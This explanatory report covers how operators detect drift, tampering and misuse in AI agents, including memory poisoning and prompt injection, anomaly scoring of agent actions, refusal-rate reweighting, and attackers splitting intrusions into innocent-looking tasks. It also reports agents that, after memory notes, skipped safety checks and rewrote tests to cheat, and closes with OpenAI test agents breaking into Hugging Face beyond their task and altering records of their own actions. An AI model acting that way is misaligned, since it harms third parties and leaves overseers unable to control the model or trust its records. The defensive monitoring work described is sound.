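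| Persona vectors | Weights and a chosen trait | Deliberate changes to a model's character |
| Linear probes | Activations during use | Planted sleeper agents |
| Auditing agents | The dataset and both versions of the model | Planted harmful fine-tuning |
| Microsoft's scanner | The suspect's weights | Planted backdoors |

The political censorship comes closest to a real case, because the researchers had not added it themselves. Haselhorst and colleagues examined two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, for unusual behaviour on sensitive political topics. For Qwen2.5, their ranking scored 0.54 with one measure of the difference in activations and 0.30 with another, compared with 0.16 for a random order. But the censorship was presumably the developer's choice rather than tampering, and the researchers knew which topics to expect.

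Changes that researchers plant in test models may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually train a test model to have one strong, narrow behaviour, to be sure it is there, and Minder and colleagues' results suggest that such training leaves unusually clear traces. Qin, Hua and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did and only had to find its trigger.

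## Detecting drift in agents whose weights have not changed

An agent whose weights exactly match the approved files can still start to act differently, because its behaviour also depends on everything it reads. For example, an online shop's refund agent might normally check the refund policy before it pays. It might stop checking near the end of a long conversation in which a manager approved twenty refunds in a row, or because it saved a note in an earlier session saying that checks are unnecessary. Someone may have rewritten the policy document it retrieves, or the payment tool's supplier may have edited the tool's description so that the tool seems to do the check itself. A customer's email may contain a sentence that the agent treats as an order from the shop. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent will read.

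Restarting the agent clears the conversation but leaves the note, the document and the tool as they were, so some drift ends with the session and some carries over into the next.

### Drift within a session

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured "goal drift", an agent's tendency to move away from the objective in its instructions. Four models from 2024 managed a simulated share portfolio, with orders either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails nudged each agent towards the opposite goal, but never told it outright to switch. The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no nudges:

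$$GD=\max(0,\;\phi_{\text{baseline}}-\phi_{\text{nudged}})$$

Here *φ* is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that suited its goal. If that share is 80% in the baseline run and 60% in the nudged run, the drift is 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, the average drift over 20 pairs of runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those with the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model.

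In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profits, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. The agents generally drifted more by failing to act, such as not selling their old high-emission stocks, than by buying the wrong ones. A log has no entry for a sale that never happened, so anyone monitoring an agent needs to know which actions to expect.

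Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with a single token repeated to the same length, so the length of the conversation does not seem to be the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that the agents were imitating their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

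Newer models resist the nudges much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. A company that starts a job with a cheap model and finishes it with a better one could therefore carry over the cheap model's drift.

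Someone with the weights can also look for a change of character in the model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 characters, such as a jester or an oracle, and as they answered normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average activations in these two cases. It works like a persona vector, but it measures how far a model is from its usual character rather than how strongly it shows one trait.

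The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI.

The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so a model can move a long way in one turn. Models further from their usual character were more likely to answer harmful questions, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39–0.52). A model playing an angel was about as far from its usual character as one playing a demon, but much less harmful. A large distance is therefore a good reason to read the conversation, but it doesn't prove that something has gone wrong.

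A tester who cannot see the activations can question a copy of the session. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real coding sessions at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They then threw each copy away, so the question could not affect the real session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

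In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than with filler, on a scale from 0 to 3 for sounding like a normal assistant. The change usually appeared early, did not keep growing, and persisted when the software summarised the conversation to save space. This does not necessarily contradict the stable coding conversations that Lu and colleagues found, because they measured activations during short, simulated chats about code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after real work. The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main AI judge found an average gap of only 0.165 points, and when five judges were compared, they disagreed even about its direction.

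### How memory carries drift into later sessions

Memory can make an agent less safe even if nobody attacks it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task where the agent should have checked before acting, such as changing where a payment would go.

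Without a note, the agents skipped the check in under 1% of runs. With one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66–81% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. The notes often turned a remark about one chore into a general rule, and 93% of 599 notes were rated broader than the user's request. But the breadth of a note did not reliably predict unsafe actions, so an operator cannot find the problem just by reading the notes. Even complete transcripts of the chores, which did not broaden the request, raised the rate of skipped checks to 10–60%.

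Agents that had correctly updated outdated software tests also went on to rewrite correct tests so that they no longer detected real faults. On a benchmark where passing the tests requires cheating, notes from repairing outdated tests raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Nearly all the models came from one company. The researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to expose this failure, so the rates in ordinary use may be much lower.

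Stored preferences can also affect the details of an action. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with memories of traits such as thrift or impatience, in situations where those traits should not have mattered. The memories led the models to choose worse tool settings 38–83% of the time, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories.

Other changes build up slowly. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort a memory. For example, "wants cheap hotels when travelling alone" might become "wants cheap hotels" and later "always wants the cheapest option". Notes about safety can also get lost among a growing number of notes about tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that each update may look reasonable by itself. An operator should therefore compare an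 agent's memory with an approved early version as well as with yesterday's version.

### Memory poisoning

In memory poisoning, an outsider gets false or malicious content into an agent's memory. It often begins with prompt injection. The agent reads text containing a planted instruction, and at the end of the session its software saves a summary that includes the instruction. The next session loads the same memory, where the instruction may look like the user's own preference. If the agent obeys it, the software may save a record of that too, and deleting the original entry will then not remove every copy.

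*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) followed one planted text through later sessions with five memory systems. In the basic test, the systems retrieved the text in 33–90% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 8–21%. In a longer test, the text's influence faded in four systems, but in the fifth, Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, however, the agent acted on the text in at most 5.3% of tasks with any system, and in none with Letta. Operators should therefore test with a memory as full as the one their agent uses.

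A test of a freshly started agent misses memory poisoning because the agent's memory is empty. A test that keeps the memory may also miss it if the test request does not cause the agent to retrieve the planted entry. According to *MemPoison* (2026), some entries do harm only in combination with others or after a particular trigger, which makes them harder to detect. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

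A better test restarts the agent, clears the conversation, keeps everything on disk and then makes an ordinary request. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) uses this design. The disk holds more than the agent's official memory. *ZoneClaw* (2026) transferred an agent's working files to a new machine and a new process with no conversation history, to see whether an earlier injection still had an effect.

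Some faults show up only if a session continues. The Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning, for instance, affected only sessions that users had left idle. Testers therefore need to check long-running sessions as well as restarted ones.

### Scoring an agent's actions

An operator can look for drift in what an agent does, without knowing what caused it:

1. The software logs each action with its tool, its target and its authorisation. For a refund, the log would give the payment tool, the amount and the card, and the rule or person that allowed the payment. The log should also list the memories and documents that the agent had just retrieved.
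2. The operator collects runs that people have checked, groups them by task and counts how often each type of action follows each other type. These counts are the baseline.
3. For each new run, the software calculates how improbable its sequence of actions is under the baseline.
4. The operator sets a threshold using other approved runs, so that the false alarm rate is known before monitoring starts.
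5. When a run exceeds the threshold, the operator gives the same task to a clean copy of the agent with no memory and compares the results.

*TraceAegis* (2025) builds its baseline from each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, so the log does not have to include the model's reasoning. A company can record this data at the gateway between the agent and its tools.

If *a<sub>t</sub>* is the action at step *t*, the improbability score in bits is

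$$S=-\sum_t\log_2 P(a_t\mid a_{t-1}).$$

The probabilities below are invented. They describe the shop's refund agent.

| Action | Next action | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read request | 1.00 |
| Read request | Look up order | 0.90 |
| Look up order | Check policy | 0.80 |
| Look up order | Pay refund | 0.10 |
| Look up order | Change customer's bank details | 0.005 |
| Check policy | Pay refund | 0.60 |
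| Change customer's bank details | Pay refund | 0.20 |
| Pay refund | Email customer | 0.95 |
| Email customer | End | 0.95 |

In a normal refund, the agent reads the request, looks up the order, checks the policy, makes the payment and sends an email. The probability of this sequence is 1.00 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.39, which gives a score of 1.4 bits. If the agent changes the customer's bank details instead of checking the policy, the probability falls to 0.0008 and the score rises to 10.3 bits. With a threshold of 8 bits, only the second run would raise an alarm.

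If one action never followed another in the baseline, that transition would have a probability of zero and an infinite score, so the operator should add a small number to every count. Long runs also score higher than short ones because they have more steps. Dividing by the number of steps corrects for this but can hide one very strange action in a long run, so it helps to check the highest-scoring step too.

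### Rare tasks and ordinary steps

Either a thief redirecting a refund or a customer who has closed an old bank account could have triggered the alarm at 10.3 bits, because both produce the same sequence and the same score. The baseline shows only that the sequence is rare, and a legitimate task that comes up twice a year will always be rare. To tell the two apart, the operator has to check who asked for the change and whether the shop confirmed their identity.

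Harmful runs can also score low. If the agent skips the policy check and issues the refund straight after looking up the order, the score is 3.6 bits, well below the threshold. The agents in Liang and colleagues' experiments also skipped a check. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that omissions look like ordinary text and tool use. A fixed rule that blocks any refund without a policy check would work better here than a probability-based score.

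A thief could even follow the normal sequence of actions. If a planted instruction changes only the card that receives the money, the score stays at 1.4 bits because the types of action are the same. To detect this, the software would have to compare that card with the one that paid for the order. Similarly, an agent may routinely read customer records and send emails, and leak data only when it emails one customer's record to somebody else. An attacker could also spread the steps over several sessions, none of which would look unusual.

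### How well detectors work

Published false alarm rates are scarce, and some are very high. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a classifier trained on 35,000 synthetic records of agent activity that raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data. It also reports that TraceAegis achieved an F1 score above 0.94. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But TraceAegis needs labelled examples for each kind of task, which would be hard to collect for tasks that rarely occur. F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test, so an operator cannot use it alone to predict how many false alarms will occur in normal use.

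Language models do not reliably detect problems by reading an agent's log. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggled to distinguish abnormal runs from normal ones, and that a model trained for the task did better. On the related problem of detecting runs that falsely appear successful, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites a study that tried five AI judges with five prompts each and found that no combination had an AUC above 0.65.

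An alarm can correctly detect a problem that has nothing to do with an attack. *OpenClawBench* (2026) collected 31,264 agent runs and used an AI judge to label problems in how the agents worked. Nearly one in 11 successful runs had such a problem. If an operator treated each of these as a possible break-in, 1,000 successful runs a day would lead to about 90 investigations.

Detectors can also look for poisoned material before it enters memory. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), probes of a model's activations achieved an AUC above 0.95 after training on only 125 documents. The method is promising for companies that run open models, but customers of closed services cannot use it.

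### Comparing the agent with a clean copy

Comparing an agent with a clean copy can help show whether memory caused a suspicious action. The copy has the same weights, system prompt, tools and task, but an empty memory and clean working files. Both agents should use simulated tools so that the test has no real effects, such as paying refunds. Because agents vary from run to run, the operator must repeat the task with each of them. If memory raises the rate of unsafe actions from 1% to 35%, about 20 runs of each agent would usually reveal the difference. If a poisoned memory affects only 5% of runs and the clean copy never misbehaves, detecting the difference would take about 150 runs of each.

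Memory is supposed to change some of what an agent does, so a difference between the deployed agent and a clean copy is not always a fault. An agent that remembers a customer's address will fill in a form differently from one that does not. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which the right action did not depend on memory, and an operator can do the same. The comparison also misses faults that both agents share. If someone has altered the refund policy, a clean copy that retrieves the same document will make the same mistake. The operator should therefore also replace the documents and tools with approved versions, one at a time, to find out which one changes the result.

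Investigators can also test memories one at a time. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) return an agent to the moment before an action, rewrite one retrieved memory to remove any suspicious instruction, and let the agent continue. They check whether its next action changes, whether an attack or rule violation disappears, and whether a failed task now succeeds. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. If removing the instruction stops the harmful action, that memory probably caused it.

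Doing this for every memory is too slow for a live service, since an agent that retrieves four memories would need four extra runs at each step. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model to predict the results from information available to the agent before it acts. On three collections of poisoned memories, the smaller model found 48–73% of the memories that caused drift, at a false alarm rate of 10%. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, found 33–56% at the same false alarm rate.

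A 10% false alarm rate is still high when harmful memories are rare. In one of the tests, about 4% of the memories caused drift and the detector found 55% of them. Out of 1,000 memories, it would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag about 96. That may be acceptable if the software only reruns the task without the flagged memory, but deleting every flagged memory would remove about four harmless ones for each harmful one.

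## Telling misuse from a change in the model

If a chatbot refuses more requests this month than last month, it may have become stricter, or people may be asking it for more dangerous things. Statistics from live traffic combine both effects. An operator who misreads them may retrain a model that has not changed, or overlook a weakened safeguard because the overall figure looks normal.

### Separating requests from responses

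Suppose the operator sorts requests into types. If *s<sub>k</sub>* is the share of traffic that belongs to type *k*, and *r<sub>k</sub>* is the share of those requests that the model refuses, the overall refusal rate is

$$R=\sum_k s_k r_k.$$

Misuse changes the mix of requests a model receives, while drift changes how often the model gives a particular response, such as a refusal, to each type of request. For example, a model that refuses 1% of ordinary requests and 60% of risky ones will refuse about 1.6% of all requests when risky ones make up 1% of traffic (0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 60%). If risky requests rise to 3% of traffic, the overall refusal rate rises to about 2.8%, even though the model has not changed.

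Now suppose that in the same month a faulty update lowers the refusal rate for risky requests to 40%. Out of every 10,000 requests, the model now answers 180 risky ones, up from 40 originally. But the overall refusal rate is 2.2%, still above the original 1.6%, so a manager who watches only that number would think the model had become more cautious.

Reference prompts separate the two effects because their mix never changes. An operator can also reweight live traffic to a fixed mix by applying this month's refusal rate for each type of request to last month's shares. This gives 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40%, or 1.4%. Last month's rate was 1.6%, so the model has become less strict. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in countries with different age structures.

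| Overall refusal rate | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's requests | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| This month's requests | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The update lowers the refusal rate by 0.2 percentage points on last month's mix of requests and by 0.6 points on this month's. Both figures are correct, since a weaker safeguard lowers the overall rate more when more requests are risky, so the operator should state which mix they used. They should also report the rate for each type of request, because an overall fall of 0.2 points looks trivial even though the rate for risky requests fell by 20 points.

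Reweighting can still mislead if the requests within a type have changed. Suppose the model refuses 80% of blunt dangerous requests and 20% of those disguised as fiction or research. If two thirds of risky requests are blunt, it refuses 60% overall. If disguises become more common and only a third are blunt, it refuses 40%. The faulty update caused the same fall, but here the model has not changed. Reference prompts would distinguish the two cases, because the model's answers to them would change only after the faulty update. If the previous version is still available, the operator can also send it a sample of this month's requests and compare its refusals with the current version's.

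Users also react to the answers they get. If everyone whose dangerous request is refused keeps trying until one succeeds, and every attempt has the same chance of success, a 60% refusal rate leads to an average of 2.5 attempts per person and a 40% rate to 1.7. Weakening the safeguard would then cut risky requests by a third, even though just as many people wanted dangerous answers. Counting only each person's first attempt avoids this problem. The program that sorts the requests should also not see the replies, since it might label a request risky because the model refused it.

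### How providers find misuse

The most direct method is a classifier that scores each exchange for signs that it breaks the provider's rules. Google uses classifiers on its Gemini models, along with protections inside the models and bans on malicious accounts. A classifier can act immediately, but an exchange that looks innocent on its own provides little evidence of misuse.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) checked Anthropic's classifiers by having a Claude model rate how concerning a sample of conversations was. Across groups of similar conversations, the classifiers' results agreed fairly well with the model's ratings, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers flagged harmless advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In one group of unconstrained role play on sensitive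 themes, they flagged 31% of conversations. The comparison treats the Claude model's ratings as correct, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be the model's.

Clio, the tool behind this check, also lets analysts find kinds of use that nobody thought to look for:

1. A model describes each conversation, for instance by the task the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software converts the descriptions into vectors and groups the ones that are close together.
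3. A model gives each group a title and a summary, and the software arranges the groups in a hierarchy.
4. Analysts browse the groups on a map, which they can colour by size, growth or the share of refusals.

Clio recovered the correct topics with 94% accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Each group's size and share of refusals correspond to *s<sub>k</sub>* and *r<sub>k</sub>* in the formula, so a tool like this could supply the request types for reweighting. The operator would have to keep the same groups from month to month, because regrouping the conversations would change what each type contains.

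In ordinary use, Clio discards groups that come from only a few accounts, and a model removes any summary that contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) challenges these protections by studying how to extract private information from Clio's results. In safety investigations, Anthropic turns off both protections, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts.

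This can reveal misuse spread over many accounts. In one case, people used different accounts to ask Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic in a large group of conversations. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were being used together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure for sexual role play. In several of the schemes, the wording varied enough to evade a simple text search.

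Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it does not help with rare events, such as one conversation about a weapon. It also cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Tamkin and colleagues treat its results as leads, and Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on them. Similar content is weak evidence that two networks are connected. OpenAI found that an account in one covert operation had posted the same images as an earlier Chinese operation, but judged the overlap insufficient to establish a connection.

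### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that is the best-known case of misuse not apparent from individual exchanges. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

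The attackers had built software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also claimed to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

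Anthropic was convinced by two features of the traffic that Claude was doing most of the work. At its peak, the traffic reached thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to somebody. A company that uses Claude to process its own records might produce both patterns, so neither proves misuse.

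Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the attackers altered the model. Reference prompts would have shown no drift, and the overall refusal rate might hardly have changed, because the attackers had found a way to make requests that Claude usually accepted.

Outsiders could verify very little of this. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the attackers' tools and IP addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that the company had shared indicators privately but that he could not disclose all the evidence that pointed to China.

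Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, objected that outsiders still did not know how often humans had to intervene, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done. Klein himself described building the attack software, which people did, as the hardest part. Anthropic originally wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second and corrected this the next day, but no outsider could have calculated the right figure without the logs.

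### Threat reports from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company says GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals and lone activists. This time it published indicators of compromise for several cases.

Stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, make misuse particularly hard to distinguish from a change in ordinary use. One activist who attacked European political parties ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the rightful owners' requests. To the provider, this looks like an established customer whose habits have changed. The customer may notice only that the model is refusing a larger share of requests, and assume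 the model has changed. Breaking the requests down by key, network address and time of day could show that some come from somebody else.

Attackers can also spread their requests across many accounts. The Japanese technology site ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026) describes an attempt, included in Google's September 2026 threat report, to copy one of Google's models by training another model on its answers. The attempt used more than 100 million prompts, and such campaigns divide their requests among thousands of credentials and fraudulent accounts. If a campaign sent 100 million prompts from 5,000 accounts over 100 days, each account would average 200 prompts a day, which is unremarkable for a business. Google's next report, in November, warned of a trade in unauthorised access to powerful models, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks,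 often without human help*.

OpenAI's cases show that a provider depends on evidence from outside its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake research institute.

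The newest OpenAI report, from October, covers a Russian operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. A propaganda classifier would be unlikely to flag internal reports like these, though an investigator can learn a great deal about an operation from them.

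Each provider also sees only part of the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use several AI models at different stages. Providers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its own are notable examples rather than typical misuse. An operator can therefore use the reports to learn how attackers work, but not to estimate what share of its own traffic is misuse.

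### When misuse changes the system

Misuse can cause drift if the system stores or learns from what its users do. The classic example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to imitate a young American woman. Within hours Tay was repeating users' offensive remarks, and it later produced racist and political posts of its own. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

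It is hard to tell from the posts how much Tay had learned. A chatbot that repeats an insult when a user tells it to has not necessarily changed, but one that insults the next user unprompted probably has. Today a tester could find out by starting a new session and comparing the system with a clean copy.

Misuse could also change a model more slowly, through users' ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 used them as a training signal, and a coordinated group could try to exploit such a signal. Suppose answers on one subject get 1,000 ratings a week, each from a different person, and 60% are favourable. If a group with 200 accounts adds five favourable ratings from each, the share rises to 80%. Counting only one rating per account would keep the share to 67%. The effect on the model would appear only after the next round of training, possibly months after the provider had banned the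 accounts.

Conversations can enter training data in the same way, depending on the provider's policy. When Tamkin and colleagues described Clio in 2024, Anthropic did not train its models on users' conversations by default. An agent's memory can change much sooner, without any training. If several users share the memory, one person can plant an instruction that affects the other users, which is a form of memory poisoning.

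Some attackers tamper with the software around the model. According to Hindustan Times, Google found that a North Korean group had altered a settings file for Claude Code, so that starting the program also downloaded a backdoor (here, a hidden way into the victim's computer). The change affected the victims' installations, so Claude would have behaved normally for everyone else.

The provider's response to misuse can also cause drift. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks. Tamkin and colleagues had found that an earlier classifier wrongly flagged programming questions related to security, so a stricter one could easily block more legitimate work. A security engineer whose requests began to fail would be seeing a real change in the system, made deliberately by the provider in response to other people's misuse.

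### What to inspect after misuse

Banning an account stops its requests but does not remove what it has left in the system. What the operator needs to inspect depends on what the account could access.

| What the account could reach | What to inspect | Evidence of a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Its own conversations only | Answers to reference prompts from before and after the misuse | Changed answers, which would suggest some other cause |
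| Memory or shared documents | Everything the account wrote, and any summaries made from it | A clean copy without those entries behaves differently |
| Ratings or conversations kept for training | Which training runs used them | Versions trained on them behave differently on related prompts |
| Other customers' keys | Each key's requests, by address and time | Requests that the rightful owner did not make |
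| Settings files or tools | Current files, compared with the approved ones | A difference that nobody authorised |
| Nothing, but the provider tightened its filters | Refusals of harmless requests before and after | More refusals of harmless requests |

The operator should repeat these checks for every linked account, since the first account found may have done little of the damage. Until the checks are complete, the operator should also withhold the accounts' ratings and conversations from future training. If a model has already trained on them, deleting the data will not undo the effect. The provider can restore an earlier version or retrain without the data, then compare that model's responses with the affected model's on the same prompts.

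## Investigating a suspected compromise

An investigator who suspects that an intruder has compromised a system should save everything before changing the system. The investigator will feel pressure to repair it immediately, and reinstalling the approved version may fix a chatbot within minutes, but it can also overwrite the altered file that would have shown what happened.

| Step | Records it needs | Question that stays open without them |
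|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the evidence | Logs, files, memory and settings of the system as it is running | What exactly was running when it misbehaved? |
| 2. Confirm the shift | Stored reference prompts, raw answers and test settings | Did the behaviour change, or did people only start to notice it? |
| 3. Date the onset | Dated test results, live traffic and a log of changes | Which changes came too late to be the cause? |
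| 4. Restore one layer at a time | An approved copy of every layer | Which of the differences caused the shift? |
| 5. Identify affected outputs and users | Logs that link each answer to a version and a user | Who needs a warning or a correction? |
| 6. Test the restored system | A baseline from before the onset | Is the system back to normal, or just better than it was last week? |

A customer of a closed service can carry out the fourth step only for the layers they control, such as their own prompt and documents. If the shift persists after they restore all of these, the cause is probably on the provider's side, and only the provider can investigate further.

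### An invented case

In this invented case, a pharmacy chain uses its own servers to run a chatbot built on an open model. On 9 June, a pharmacist reports that several customers on blood thinners have asked for the same herbal sleep remedy, which the chatbot had recommended and which can interfere with their medicine.

The investigator takes the chatbot offline at 11:10 but leaves the server running. She copies the server's disk and logs, as well as the settings and text in its memory, because a running program may be using settings or text that differ from those on the disk. She stores the copies and their hashes where the chatbot's administrators cannot change them, and suspends the automatic deletion of old logs.

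The weights and the system prompt in the company's code store match their approved hashes. But the prompt in the server's memory has an extra sentence, which tells the chatbot to recommend the remedy to people who sleep badly. The document index and the safety filter also differ from the last approved record. The extra sentence looks suspicious, but it doesn't yet prove what caused the chatbot's behaviour. The sentence might have no effect on the model, and the new documents might contain an advertisement for the remedy.

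To confirm the shift, she runs the preserved copy on an isolated machine and sends it 100 stored reference prompts about sleep, four times each. It recommends the remedy in 92 of the 400 answers. The company had sent the same prompts every Monday, but its reports covered only how often the chatbot referred people to a pharmacist, which had hardly changed. The company kept the raw answers, so she scores them again, this time for the remedy. The chatbot recommended it in none of the answers from 18 and 25 May, 90 from 1 June and 94 from 8 June. The shift therefore began between 25 May and 1 June, more than a week before the pharmacist's report. The filter changed on 2 June, so it cannot have started the shift.

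Live traffic narrows the date further. The first customer to receive the recommendation got it at 22:40 on 28 May. The change may have happened earlier, because even the altered chatbot gives mostly normal answers. If a change affects a share *p* of answers, the chance that the next *n* answers all look normal is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With *p* = 0.23, the chance of 12 normal answers in a row is about 4%. The previous 12 questions about sleep had arrived since 18:00, so the change probably happened after that. Dating a change that affected one answer in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 normal answers. For a gradual change, the last day a CUSUM chart was at zero gives a rough start date.

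The server's access log shows two changes that evening. At 19:00 the company rebuilt the document index. At 21:32 someone using a former contractor's account added the sentence to the prompt through an administration page, bypassing the code store. The times alone don't establish which change was responsible, so the investigator restores the layers one at a time.

| Configuration | Answers that recommend the remedy, out of 400 |
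|---|---|
| Preserved copy | 92 |
| Preserved copy with the approved filter | 95 |
| Preserved copy with the approved document index | 88 |
| Preserved copy with the approved system prompt | 0 |
| Approved system with the altered system prompt | 91 |

The differences between 88, 92 and 95 could easily be due to chance. Restoring the prompt stops the recommendations, and adding the altered prompt to the approved system brings them back. She needs both tests because layers can interact. If the prompt and the documents had each promoted the remedy, restoring only one might have changed little, and she could have wrongly ruled out both. If the sentence had worked only with the new documents, restoring either layer would have stopped the recommendations, and she might have blamed whichever she tried first. Anthropic's engineers used the same approach within a single layer when they removed lines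 from Claude Code's prompt to measure each one's effect.

The logs contain 171 answers that recommended the remedy. To protect privacy, the company removes the account number from each conversation after seven days, so it can match only 104 of these answers to customers. It can contact those customers directly but has to warn the rest with a public notice. A search for the remedy's name would miss answers that left out a warning about some other product. To find those, the investigator sends the stored questions to the approved version and compares its answers with the ones customers received. She also checks what else the contractor's account changed.

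Finally, she installs the approved versions and closes the account and the administration page. She then sends the full set of reference prompts, including those on other subjects, through the public website, so that they take the same route as customers' questions. She compares the answers with those from 25 May, because the altered chatbot wrote the answers from 8 June. The restored chatbot recommends the remedy in none of the 400 answers about sleep, although its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. She still does not know who changed the prompt. The log identifies the account, but either the contractor or someone who stole the password may have used it.

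### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the agents and given them the test, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, but they went beyond it without permission. No outsider had tampered with the agents, so checking their weights against approved hashes would have revealed nothing. However, the agents tampered with OpenAI's software and some records of their own actions.

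Establishing who was responsible required records from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing the source. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI to examine its agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. It had also found the same account and the address of an OpenAI server.

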